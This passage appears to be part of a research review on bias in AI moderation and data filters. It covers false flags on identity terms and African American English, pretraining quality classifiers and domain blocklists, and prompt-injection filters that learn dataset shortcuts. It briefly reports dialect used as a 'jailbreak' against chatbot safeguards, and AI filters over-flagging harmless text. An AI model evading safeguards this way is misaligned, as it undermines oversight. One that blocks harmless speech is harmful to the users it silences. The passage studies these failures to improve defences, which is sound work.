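Moderation systems for generative AI also make more errors on text about identity groups. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five systems on about 544,000 short posts and 24,000 longer texts. The longer texts were mostly plot summaries of films and television shows. For each of nine groups, the researchers divided the false positive rate on texts related to the group by the rate on all texts. A ratio of 2 means a system wrongly flags harmless text about that group twice as often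 as harmless text in general. For Google's general moderation system and Perspective, a comment-scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, they compared median scores instead. The table shows the group with the worst ratio in each case.

| System | Short posts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| Perspective | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
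| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Anthropic's Claude | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

OpenAI's system wrongly flagged about 3% of the longer texts overall, so a ratio of 5.05 for men means it wrongly flagged about 15% of the ones about men. Claude, which the researchers prompted to act as a moderator, wrongly flagged 25% of them. Claude's results on short posts are harder to interpret, because multiplying its overall false positive rate of 60% by a ratio of 1.97 gives a rate above 100%.

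The errors affected majority groups as well as minorities, so bias against minorities doesn't fully explain them. Text about non-Christian religions was the only kind that every system was more likely to flag wrongly after the researchers controlled for length, type of text and slurs. According to their model, this topic multiplied the odds of a false flag by about 3.1 for OpenAI, 3.8 for Claude and 5.4 for Llama Guard, a filter built on Meta's Llama model.

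The researchers tested how much of this comes from the names themselves by using short phrases that differ only in the group they name, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". On these phrases, the ratio for LGBT terms was about 3.6 for both OpenAI and Perspective, but below 1 for Llama Guard and Claude. OpenAI had trained its filter on similar phrases, which brought its ratio to about zero for most groups but not for sexual orientation. The ratio for non-Christian religions was below 1 in every system except Google's, so most of the effect in the real posts seems to come from the surrounding text.

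Some of that surrounding text may deserve a flag. When Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of OpenAI's false positives on short posts, they found biased speech against a named group in 23. The original annotators had called these posts harmless, but another reader might disagree. The labels for the plot summaries are also proxies, because a summary counts as harmless if the film or show is rated suitable for teenagers. Violence was the most common theme among wrongly flagged summaries in most systems, so action films could explain much of the result for men. The researchers say the plot summaries can't show that mentioning a group caused the errors. The audit also can't trace the errors to source labels, since it tested finished products and not their training data.

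*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are now replacing Perspective, which had the most even results of the five, with large language models. Chance and Chang tested eight newer systems and found that none reliably agrees with the affected communities about reclaimed slurs.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general language models with dedicated filters on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, and found that error rates varied widely. The small Llama 3.1 model flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones. Two of the older models flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. A third older model, OLMo 2, flagged few harmless texts but let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The study doesn't break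 its results down by group, so it doesn't establish whether identity bias has shrunk.

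## Dialect and the filters that misread it

Filters make extra errors on text that mentions certain groups and on text in a group's dialect. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), which more than 30 million people speak, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). AAE has its own grammar, and *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. "I be at the office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then, because "be" marks a habit. Speakers can leave out "are", as in "They walking too fast". Several negatives in one sentence don't cancel out, as in "He dont want no teacher yelling at him".

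Some words are also milder in AAE than outsiders assume. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, the comment-scoring tool, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as equally harmless, a score of 95%.

Tweets aren't labelled by dialect, so most studies of real tweets rely on a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. They matched the locations of US tweets with census data and learned which words go with neighbourhoods of different racial makeup. The model estimates how closely a tweet's language resembles African American English (AAE) or "white-aligned" English. Its estimates are proxies for dialect, based on where people were when they tweeted. Many African Americans don't use AAE, or use it only some of the time, and some people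 who use it are not African American.

### The 2019 audits

Sap and colleagues examined two sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. The Davidson data contain 24,783 tweets, found with a list of hateful terms and labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta data contain about 100,000 tweets, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the Davidson data (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the Founta data (0.35). The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in the Davidson data and 0.14 in the Founta data.

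The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and checked its errors on held-out tweets. The table shows how often each classifier assigned a label to tweets that annotators had labelled differently.

| Training data | Label wrongly assigned | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
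| Founta | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers over-flagged AAE and under-flagged white-aligned English, but overall accuracy did not reveal this. On the Davidson data, accuracy was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), because almost all the AAE tweets in that dataset were labelled "offensive" (at least seven in eight, as the error rates imply). A classifier could therefore score well by treating the dialect itself as a sign of offence.

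Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on tweets that nobody had selected for offensive words. The classifier trained on the Davidson data rated AAE tweets 38.7% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. On 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for White authors. The second gap is smaller, probably because African American authors often tweet in other varieties of English. Nobody had judged these tweets for harm, so both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each group.

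In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple word-count classifiers on five datasets, including the Davidson, Founta, and Waseem and Hovy data. They compared how the classifiers labelled 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in African American English (AAE) and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The classifiers assigned nine of the eleven negative labels, such as "sexism" and "harassment", significantly more often to the AAE group's tweets. The classifier trained on the Davidson data labelled 17.3% of that group's tweets offensive and 4.9% hateful, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% for the other group.

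To see whether a few words explained the gap, they repeated the comparison on tweets containing a widely reclaimed form of the n-word, and then on tweets containing "bitch". They conclude that the disparities tend to persist, but the results are more mixed. The classifiers with the widest gaps, trained on the Davidson and Founta data, gave almost every tweet containing either word a harmful label, whichever group wrote it. The groups differed mainly in whether their tweets got the hate label or the milder one.

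Still, fewer than 4% of the AAE group's tweets contained either word, so the two words can account for only three or four points of the gap of about 14 on the Davidson-trained classifier. The rest must come from other words, grammar or real differences in how often the two groups posted abuse. Davidson and colleagues couldn't rule out the last of these, because they had no human judgements of these tweets.

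### Swear words and grammar

Harris and colleagues looked for the features of AAE that cause the flags. They trained BERT on the Davidson and Founta data and ran it on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. The Davidson-trained model labelled 28.5% of them offensive. It flagged 27.9% of the tweets with habitual "be" and similar forms, 28.3% of those with verb forms such as "finna" (about to), and 28.7% of those with markers such as "ain't". None of these features made a flag noticeably more likely.

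Swear words mattered much more. When the researchers replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words, the share that the Davidson-trained model labelled offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%, and the share that the Founta-trained model labelled hateful fell from 27.9% to 5.5%. The altered tweets were still labelled offensive more than twice as often as AAE tweets in general. However, in a small sample of them, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning.

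Harris and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their grammar result. They compared AAE tweets with other AAE tweets, so they can't say what the grammar adds relative to the same sentence in standard English.

Whether a flag for swearing is an error depends on the platform's rules. Harris and colleagues describe the "offensive" label in the Davidson data as including any profanity, harmful or not. A platform that forbids swearing would remove more AAE even with a perfect classifier, but on a platform that forbids only abuse, removing "I saw his ass yesterday" is a mistake.

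### What annotators know about the author

Annotators can misread a dialect too. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, collecting five judgements per tweet in each of three conditions. One group of annotators saw only the tweet. A second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race.

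| AAE tweets that workers called offensive | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends the worker personally | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how offensive workers thought the tweets could be to anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced how offensive the workers themselves found them. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the labels depended partly on what workers believed about the speaker. The workers still judged each tweet, and often called it offensive even when they knew its likely origin, so this is not source labelling.

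The experiment doesn't show which judgements were right. Sap and colleagues note that some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were White, so the experiment is weak evidence of how AAE speakers would have rated the tweets.

Annotators' beliefs also matter. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared toxicity ratings with the annotators' identities and opinions. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of high scorers on that scale.

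### Filters for image generators

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) is the most detailed recent audit, and it covers filters that screen prompts for image generators. It started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, translated each one into five other varieties of English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. Each dialect prompt has a standard English counterpart, so a filter that judged only the content should treat both alike.

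They tested three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier, LatentGuard compares a prompt's internal representation with a list of harmful concepts, and the OpenAI Moderation API is a commercial service. The table shows the percentage of prompts each one flagged.

| Variety of English | Harmless, NSFW-T | Harmful, NSFW-T | Harmful, LatentGuard | Harmful, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
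| Standard American | 15.6 | 71.6 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 76.1 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 73.2 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate doubled for AAE and nearly tripled for Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans, but it halved for Jamaican English. OpenAI's filter flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety. Its detection rate for harmful prompts was 3.11 percentage points lower in AAE and 4.60 points lower in Jamaican English than in standard English. These drops are modest given that the filter already missed 70% of the harmful prompts in standard English. LatentGuard caught more of the harmful prompts in AAE. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, although those flags were correct. The filter's false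 positive rate for AAE also rose, from 3.8% to 8.1%.

A filter might react to any unusual text, so Kim and colleagues added random typos to each standard prompt as a control, until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured the distance with CLIP, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers. Typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so the text being unusual doesn't explain that filter's errors. The result is less clear for OpenAI's filter. Typos alone lowered its detection rate by 1.16 points when matched to AAE and by 2.79 points when matched to Jamaican English, so more than half of the drop for Jamaican English might have nothing to do with dialect.

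The control also can't separate dialect from the translator's other changes. One harmless prompt described a boy on a skateboard doing a "dynamic jump trick". The AAE version had him "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The filter may have reacted to the slang word "sick" rather than to anything specific to AAE. Kim and colleagues checked the translations by having a second model turn them back into standard English, and found that toxicity and meaning had barely changed. But translating back could also have removed the added slang.

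Dialect made little difference to the images the generator produced without safeguards, but it mattered more with PromptGuard, a safeguard that adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt. Kim and colleagues counted a harmless prompt as censored if the safeguard made the image match the request much less closely. By this measure, PromptGuard censored about 20% of harmless prompts in standard English and between 40% and 50% in the five dialects. They call the measure coarse, because a change of style or a badly drawn image can also reduce the match.

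They also tried OpenAI's filter in two other languages, again with machine-translated prompts. It caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German versus 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in standard Arabic versus 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

### What a few dialect examples can do

Kim and colleagues retrained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts, varying the share written in dialect while keeping the total number of prompts the same. They kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier couldn't memorise a prompt in one dialect and recognise it in another.

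| Standard English in training | Average gap in false positive rate between dialects and standard English (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 |
| 99.5% | 5.24 |
| 99% | 0.12 |
| One sixth (equal shares of all six varieties) | 0.00 |

The gap almost vanished once 1% of the training prompts, about 40 out of 4,150, were in dialect. When only 0.5% were, the results varied widely between training runs. Repeating those few dialect prompts more often in training reduced the average gap to 3.00 points, and a more complex method that focuses training on the group the classifier handles worst reduced it to 2.93. The results were nearly equal, so the benefit seems to come from more frequent training on dialect.

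Fixing a real filter would probably take many more than 40 dialect examples, because real posts are more varied and harder to judge than the prompts in this test. The harmless prompts were based on captions from one image collection, and the harmful ones came from a benchmark of risky prompts. With balanced training, the classifier was almost 100% accurate, so the two collections must have been very easy to tell apart. The dialect examples also came from the same translator as the test prompts.

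### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label text, so a model's reaction to dialect can end up in the labels used to train a filter. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded, on 20 pairs of messages with the same content. Eighteen of the models labelled the African American English version toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points, and all 19 labelled it angry more often, by an average of 15 points. With only 20 pairs, the result could depend on how Törnberg wrote them, but the agreement between models from nine organisations is striking.

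Törnberg also tested names. All 19 models were slightly more likely, by 3 points on average, to call a person hireable when the same short biography had a typically Black name instead of a White one. They were 30 points less likely to do so when a self-introduction was in AAE instead of standard English. This contrast suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to notice.

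*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) recounts a similar split, which Hofmann and colleagues described in 2024 as covert racism. Language models made fairly positive statements about African Americans when race was explicit, but associated African American English (AAE) with negative traits when dialect was the only clue to race. The split was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A test that asks a model directly about a racial group would miss this prejudice.

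Training with feedback may add to the problem. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on AAE than on mainstream English, and frequently scored AAE texts lower.

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, report a more reassuring result. They asked three small models to rate the toxicity of the same statements in 60 varieties of ten languages. Within a language, accuracy on a dialect differed from accuracy on the standard variety by about 4 points on average. The larger problem was that the models agreed with human ratings only about half the time. Faisal and colleagues tested five models in the published version and reached a similar conclusion. But similar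 accuracy doesn't rule out a bias against dialect speakers. The 2019 audits showed that a model can be equally accurate on two varieties while producing more false flags in one and missing more abuse in the other.

### Disinformation detectors and chatbots

Dialect also affects filters that look for false claims. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) used grammar rules to convert texts from nine disinformation datasets into 50 varieties of English, then tested 16 detectors. On human-written texts, detectors trained only on standard English lost 1.4 to 3.6 points of F1. Performance held steady on AI-written texts, but some detectors lost more than 33% on a mixture of the two. F1 combines missed false claims and wrongly flagged true ones, so these figures don't show which kind of error increased.

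Haq and Saldías report that dialect works as a "jailbreak" for chatbots, getting around their safeguards. They asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings about race, gender, religion and politics. Only Google's Gemma 3 declined any of them. It gave an evasive reply instead of a completion 630 times when the user claimed to be a Black man, compared with 116 times when the instruction was in AAE and did not mention race.

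The study's control condition undermines the "jailbreak" interpretation. When the instruction was in standard English and didn't mention race, Gemma gave 95 evasive replies, slightly fewer than with AAE. The large difference therefore came from stating an identity, and AAE alone did not reduce evasion. The openings were also based on Wikipedia sentences rather than harmful requests. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals, and most of the others were replies such as requests for the full prompt.

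### Real and artificial dialect

Many of these results depend on artificial dialect. Kim and colleagues generated it with a language model, Lucas and colleagues with rules, and Faisal and colleagues mostly with rules and machine translation. Törnberg added documented AAE features to constructed sentences. Haq and Saldías wrote a single AAE instruction with a language model's help and checked it against linguistic descriptions. Mire and colleagues used both human-written and machine-translated AAE.

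Artificial dialect lets researchers change the wording while keeping the content the same, which they can't do with unrelated tweets, but the results may not apply to what people really write. Rules that mostly change grammar may understate how often filters misread the dialect, because they leave out the swear words that accounted for many of the flags in Harris and colleagues' tests. A language model asked to write in African American English could overstate it, because the model may exaggerate the dialect or add slang.

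*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* avoids part of this problem by starting with 17,479 real AAE tweets and translating them into standard English. Six open models gave the two versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of cases. The two worst models also labelled two AAE versions of the same tweet inconsistently, so some of their disagreement came from general instability. When the researchers kept only tweets on which a model was consistent in AAE, 13% to 48% still got a different label in standard English. Because the models were labelling sentiment rather than harm, these percentages aren't rates of false flags.

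Testing a filter on real tweets alone can't show how often it misreads AAE either. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) used toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, to score 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless when calculating false positive rates, so the analysis can't separate errors from correct flags. Real AAE posts that AAE speakers had judged for harm would provide stronger evidence, but Harris and colleagues name the lack of such a dataset as a gap in the field.

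### Where the bias comes from

Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that part of the bias comes from annotators, but better labels alone may not remove it. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model can associate AAE with abuse even if every annotation is correct.

A filter can misread a dialect when its training data contain too few harmless examples of it, even if they contain plenty of the dialect. AAE is over-represented in the Davidson data because some of the search terms were common in AAE, but most of the AAE tweets they brought in contained swear words. The classifier with the largest gap in Kim and colleagues' retraining experiment also lacked harmless examples, because it was trained on no dialect at all.

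Source labels could add to the bias, and in theory they will wherever flagged accounts use a dialect more than other accounts do. But the evidence in this section doesn't show that they have. The gaps in the 2019 audits came from content labels, because people had judged the tweets. Kim and colleagues' retraining comes closer to testing source labels, because every harmful prompt came from one collection and every harmless prompt from another. However, the prompts in the harmful collection had been chosen for their harm, so labelling by source gave the same labels as labelling by content, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

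None of these studies trains the same classifier once on source labels and once on content labels, then compares the errors by dialect. That would require posts with both a human judgement and a record of the account's standing. The Wikipedia comments from blocked users have both, but probably contain little AAE.

Even without a direct test, we can calculate how a biased classifier could distort a list of offenders. Davidson and colleagues' Founta-trained classifier labelled 17.8% of the AAE group's tweets abusive, compared with 8.0% of the white-aligned group's. Suppose a platform gave a strike for every such label, without human review, and restricted any account with three strikes in ten posts. If every user in a group had the same rate and each post were independent, the platform would restrict about 26% of accounts in the AAE group and 4% in the white-aligned group, turning a roughly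 twofold gap in labelled posts into a roughly sixfold gap in restricted accounts. If a builder then labelled everything from restricted accounts as harmful, the next classifier would learn from that larger gap.

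## Source labels in the data and safety filters of language models

Language models first learn from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. People can't read billions of pages, so developers use automatic filters to choose which ones to keep. Some filters reject every page from a banned website, while others use a classifier trained to recognise text from trusted sources. Source labels also affect the filters that screen users' prompts, because developers often train them on a combination of entirely harmful datasets and entirely harmless ones.

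### How a quality classifier works

Developers use quality classifiers to keep useful pages and drop spam, advertising and broken text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of selecting pretraining text, describes one recipe:

1. The researchers gather 200,000 "high-quality" examples. Some come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. The rest come from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations.
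2. They draw 200,000 random pages from a web collection and label them all "low-quality".
3. They train fastText, a simple and very fast classifier, to tell the two groups apart from single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
4. They score every page in the full collection and keep the ones that most resemble the high-quality examples, such as the top 10%.

The Reddit examples reflect some judgement of content, because the recipe uses the answers with the most votes (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026). Nobody judges the web pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes that this avoids the cost of human labelling, but many of the pages are well written. In that paper's test of the same recipe, some well-formed documents got a 0% chance of being high-quality, possibly because news-style articles are common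 on the web but rare in collections of questions and answers.

The mathematics is the same as for banned accounts, with a trusted source in place of a flagged one. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that with equal numbers of examples from each side, an ideal classifier gives a text x this score:

score(x) = p_ref(x) ÷ (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is how common text like x is in the trusted collection, and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. Suppose news reports make up 10% of the web pages but only 0.5% of the trusted examples. A classifier that recognised only the type of document would give every news report a score of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10), or about 0.05, however good the reporting was.

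Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on text that a classifier had selected for its resemblance to a trusted collection. As the selection became stricter, the models' accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but they did not necessarily get better at predicting the trusted text itself. Under strict selection, some predicted it worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that the classifier helps mainly by removing the pages least like the trusted collection.

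They also tested whether the score measures quality. They argue that if it did, a model trained on high-scoring text should do better than one trained on low-scoring text, even when both are tested on low-scoring text. They saw this effect with deliberately corrupted documents but not with text ranked by the classifier, so they think the score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

### Whose writing scores well

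In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They trained it to distinguish trusted text, taken from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, from random pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then used the filter to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and compared the schools' average scores with local census data.

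Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, a school's average score was about one point out of 100 higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. These differences add up when comparing a wealthy city with a poor rural area, but all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

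Subject mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

Nobody graded the school articles, and richer schools may produce better-edited newspapers, so some of the gap could reflect real quality. But when Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other people's judgements, the two agreed poorly. The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English proficiency exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

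Some newer filters replace the source label with a language model's rating. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, a model rated sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a smaller classifier was then trained to copy the ratings. These ratings label content, but style still affects them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they examined. Across three such classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages moved from a score of two or less to above the usual cut-off. The rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, in which case part of the increase was deserved.

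Other developers combine source labels with ratings from a language model. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a classifier whose positive examples include text from trusted collections and pages that a language model rated highly. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the DataComp-LM classifier alongside one trained on synthetic text and model-rated pages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic model whose developers checked their quality classifiers against human labels. They left one web collection out of the check because it had served as the "low-quality" class for one of the classifiers.

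### African American English in pretraining text

In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues looked for African American English (AAE) in 12 pretraining collections. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, their baseline. The share was highest in RedPajama-v2, which had been filtered relatively little. They then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on texts from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a trusted source, so using a formal reference collection doesn't always lead a filter to score AAE lower.

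The filter comparison is less conclusive because of how Deas and colleagues identified AAE texts. They used texts to which Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model, built on tweets, gave a probability of AAE of at least 0.8. When AAE speakers checked a sample from another web collection, they found features of AAE in only 31% of the texts the model scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If RedPajama-v2 contains a similar share of such lists, the filters may often have removed those lists rather than AAE.

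### Blocklists of web domains

A domain blocklist applies a source label directly, without training a classifier. One common choice is the UT1 list, which schools usually use to control internet access. Both people and automated programs add to it, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that the builders of FineWeb and Llama 3 filtered their pretraining data with blocklists of this kind. The pipeline described in *FLUX* (2026) applies "unconditional rejection" to pages covered by UT1 before checking their content, which removed only 0.26% of the text.

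The UT1 blocklist groups sites by theme, and the themes include blogs as well as pornography and gambling. A school might reasonably block blogs during lessons even if they are neither harmful nor badly written, so a developer who uses the list has to choose which themes to apply.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the best account of the errors. Its blocklist had about 4.6 million addresses, mostly of adult sites, and blocked 6.04 million pages in a sample of 832 million. The builders checked every address that accounted for more than 4,000 blocked pages and found fewer than 100 wrongly listed domains, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. These domains accounted for a significant portion of the blocked text. The builders removed them from the list but didn't check smaller sites, so a harmless site with a few hundred pages would have stayed blocked.

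Some developers accept that their filters will block harmless sites. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a blocklist that included any site where the share of pages with forbidden expressions passed a very low threshold, so the developers could block a site even if over 99% of its pages had none. They acknowledge that the list includes many harmless sites, and say they preferred this to missing harmful ones.

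Judging pages by their words isn't necessarily more accurate than judging them by their source. The builders of C4, an older collection, dropped any page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the dropped pages and found that only 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Other pages were about medicine, law or politics, and some discussed same-sex marriage.

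A blocklist has one advantage over a classifier trained on the same list. If someone lists a blog by mistake, the blocklist removes only that blog from the training data, while the classifier could also lower the scores of sites that resemble it.

### What harm filters remove

A quality filter is a poor substitute for a harm filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on web text that mentioned known people. Two quality filters were less likely to remove a toxic sentence than an average one. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of those that other filters had flagged as toxic. The one trained on web pages popular with Reddit users kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the toxic ones.

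The harm filters mostly removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. For example, one filter, a list of sexual words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. This is partly because the Western women whose mentions were most often removed were pornographic actors. A developer may well want to remove that text, but doing so also changes how often women appear in the training data and in what roles.

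*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three filters for prompts and answers, again on web text. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 30.1% and 19.4%. The gap was widest for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned them, compared with 26.2% for people from other regions.

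The comparison covered only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged, so these rates are not false positive rates for ordinary web text. Among those sentences, 99.3% of the mentions of Central Americans contained a word from the list of sexual terms, so many probably came from sexual pages. HateBERT, which was retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse, flagged only 0.4% of the same mentions. This is one result for one group, but it gives no sign that using banned communities made this particular error worse.

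Stranisci and colleagues also showed two linguistics students 500 of the sentences and asked which ones they would remove from a training set. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the pretraining filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the other filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so these percentages probably overstate how often people would overrule the filters in general.

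Outsiders can't check whether the newest models have the same problems. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now tend not to publish their filtering code or its results.

### Prompt filters and datasets with only one label

If every prompt in a dataset has the same label, as in the training data for Reflex-Guard, a filter can predict the label by recognising the dataset. Classifiers learned the shuffled site labels in a similar way, by recognising outlets. Recognising the dataset also raises a filter's score on random test splits.

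*When Benchmarks Lie* measures how much this inflates results. Its 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Merging two closely related datasets left 17, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. The filters were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, a filter is trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one, with each dataset left out in turn.

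| Language model | ROC AUC, ordinary cross-validation | ROC AUC, leaving one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. The filter built on Llama wrongly flagged 0.4% of one set of ordinary instructions but 17.4% of a set of office emails. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset, while the filter built on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Commercial filters can also fail on unfamiliar data. A detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of the attacks across the collection but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

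Datasets with only one label can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, where recognising the dataset doesn't reveal a prompt's label. Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole kind of attack from the training data, so some of the drop may come from new kinds of harm rather than new styles. The AUC may also be lower because it combines scores from 17 separately trained filters whose best thresholds varied widely.

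To look for shortcuts, the study broke the models' activations into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. A feature counted as a shortcut if its weight in the classifier fell by more than half when one dataset was left out. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. Some mainly identified a dataset. Others were much more common in harmful prompts overall but got most of their weight from one dataset, so comparing how often a feature appears in harmful and harmless prompts would not have revealed them.

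But deleting Llama's 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. The study therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop. Removing the information that best identified the datasets lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, though accuracy rose 21 points on one dataset and fell 34 on another. Information about the source and information about harm seem to overlap, so removing one can damage the other. None of the seven standard remedies the study tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

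### Near-perfect scores that do not carry over

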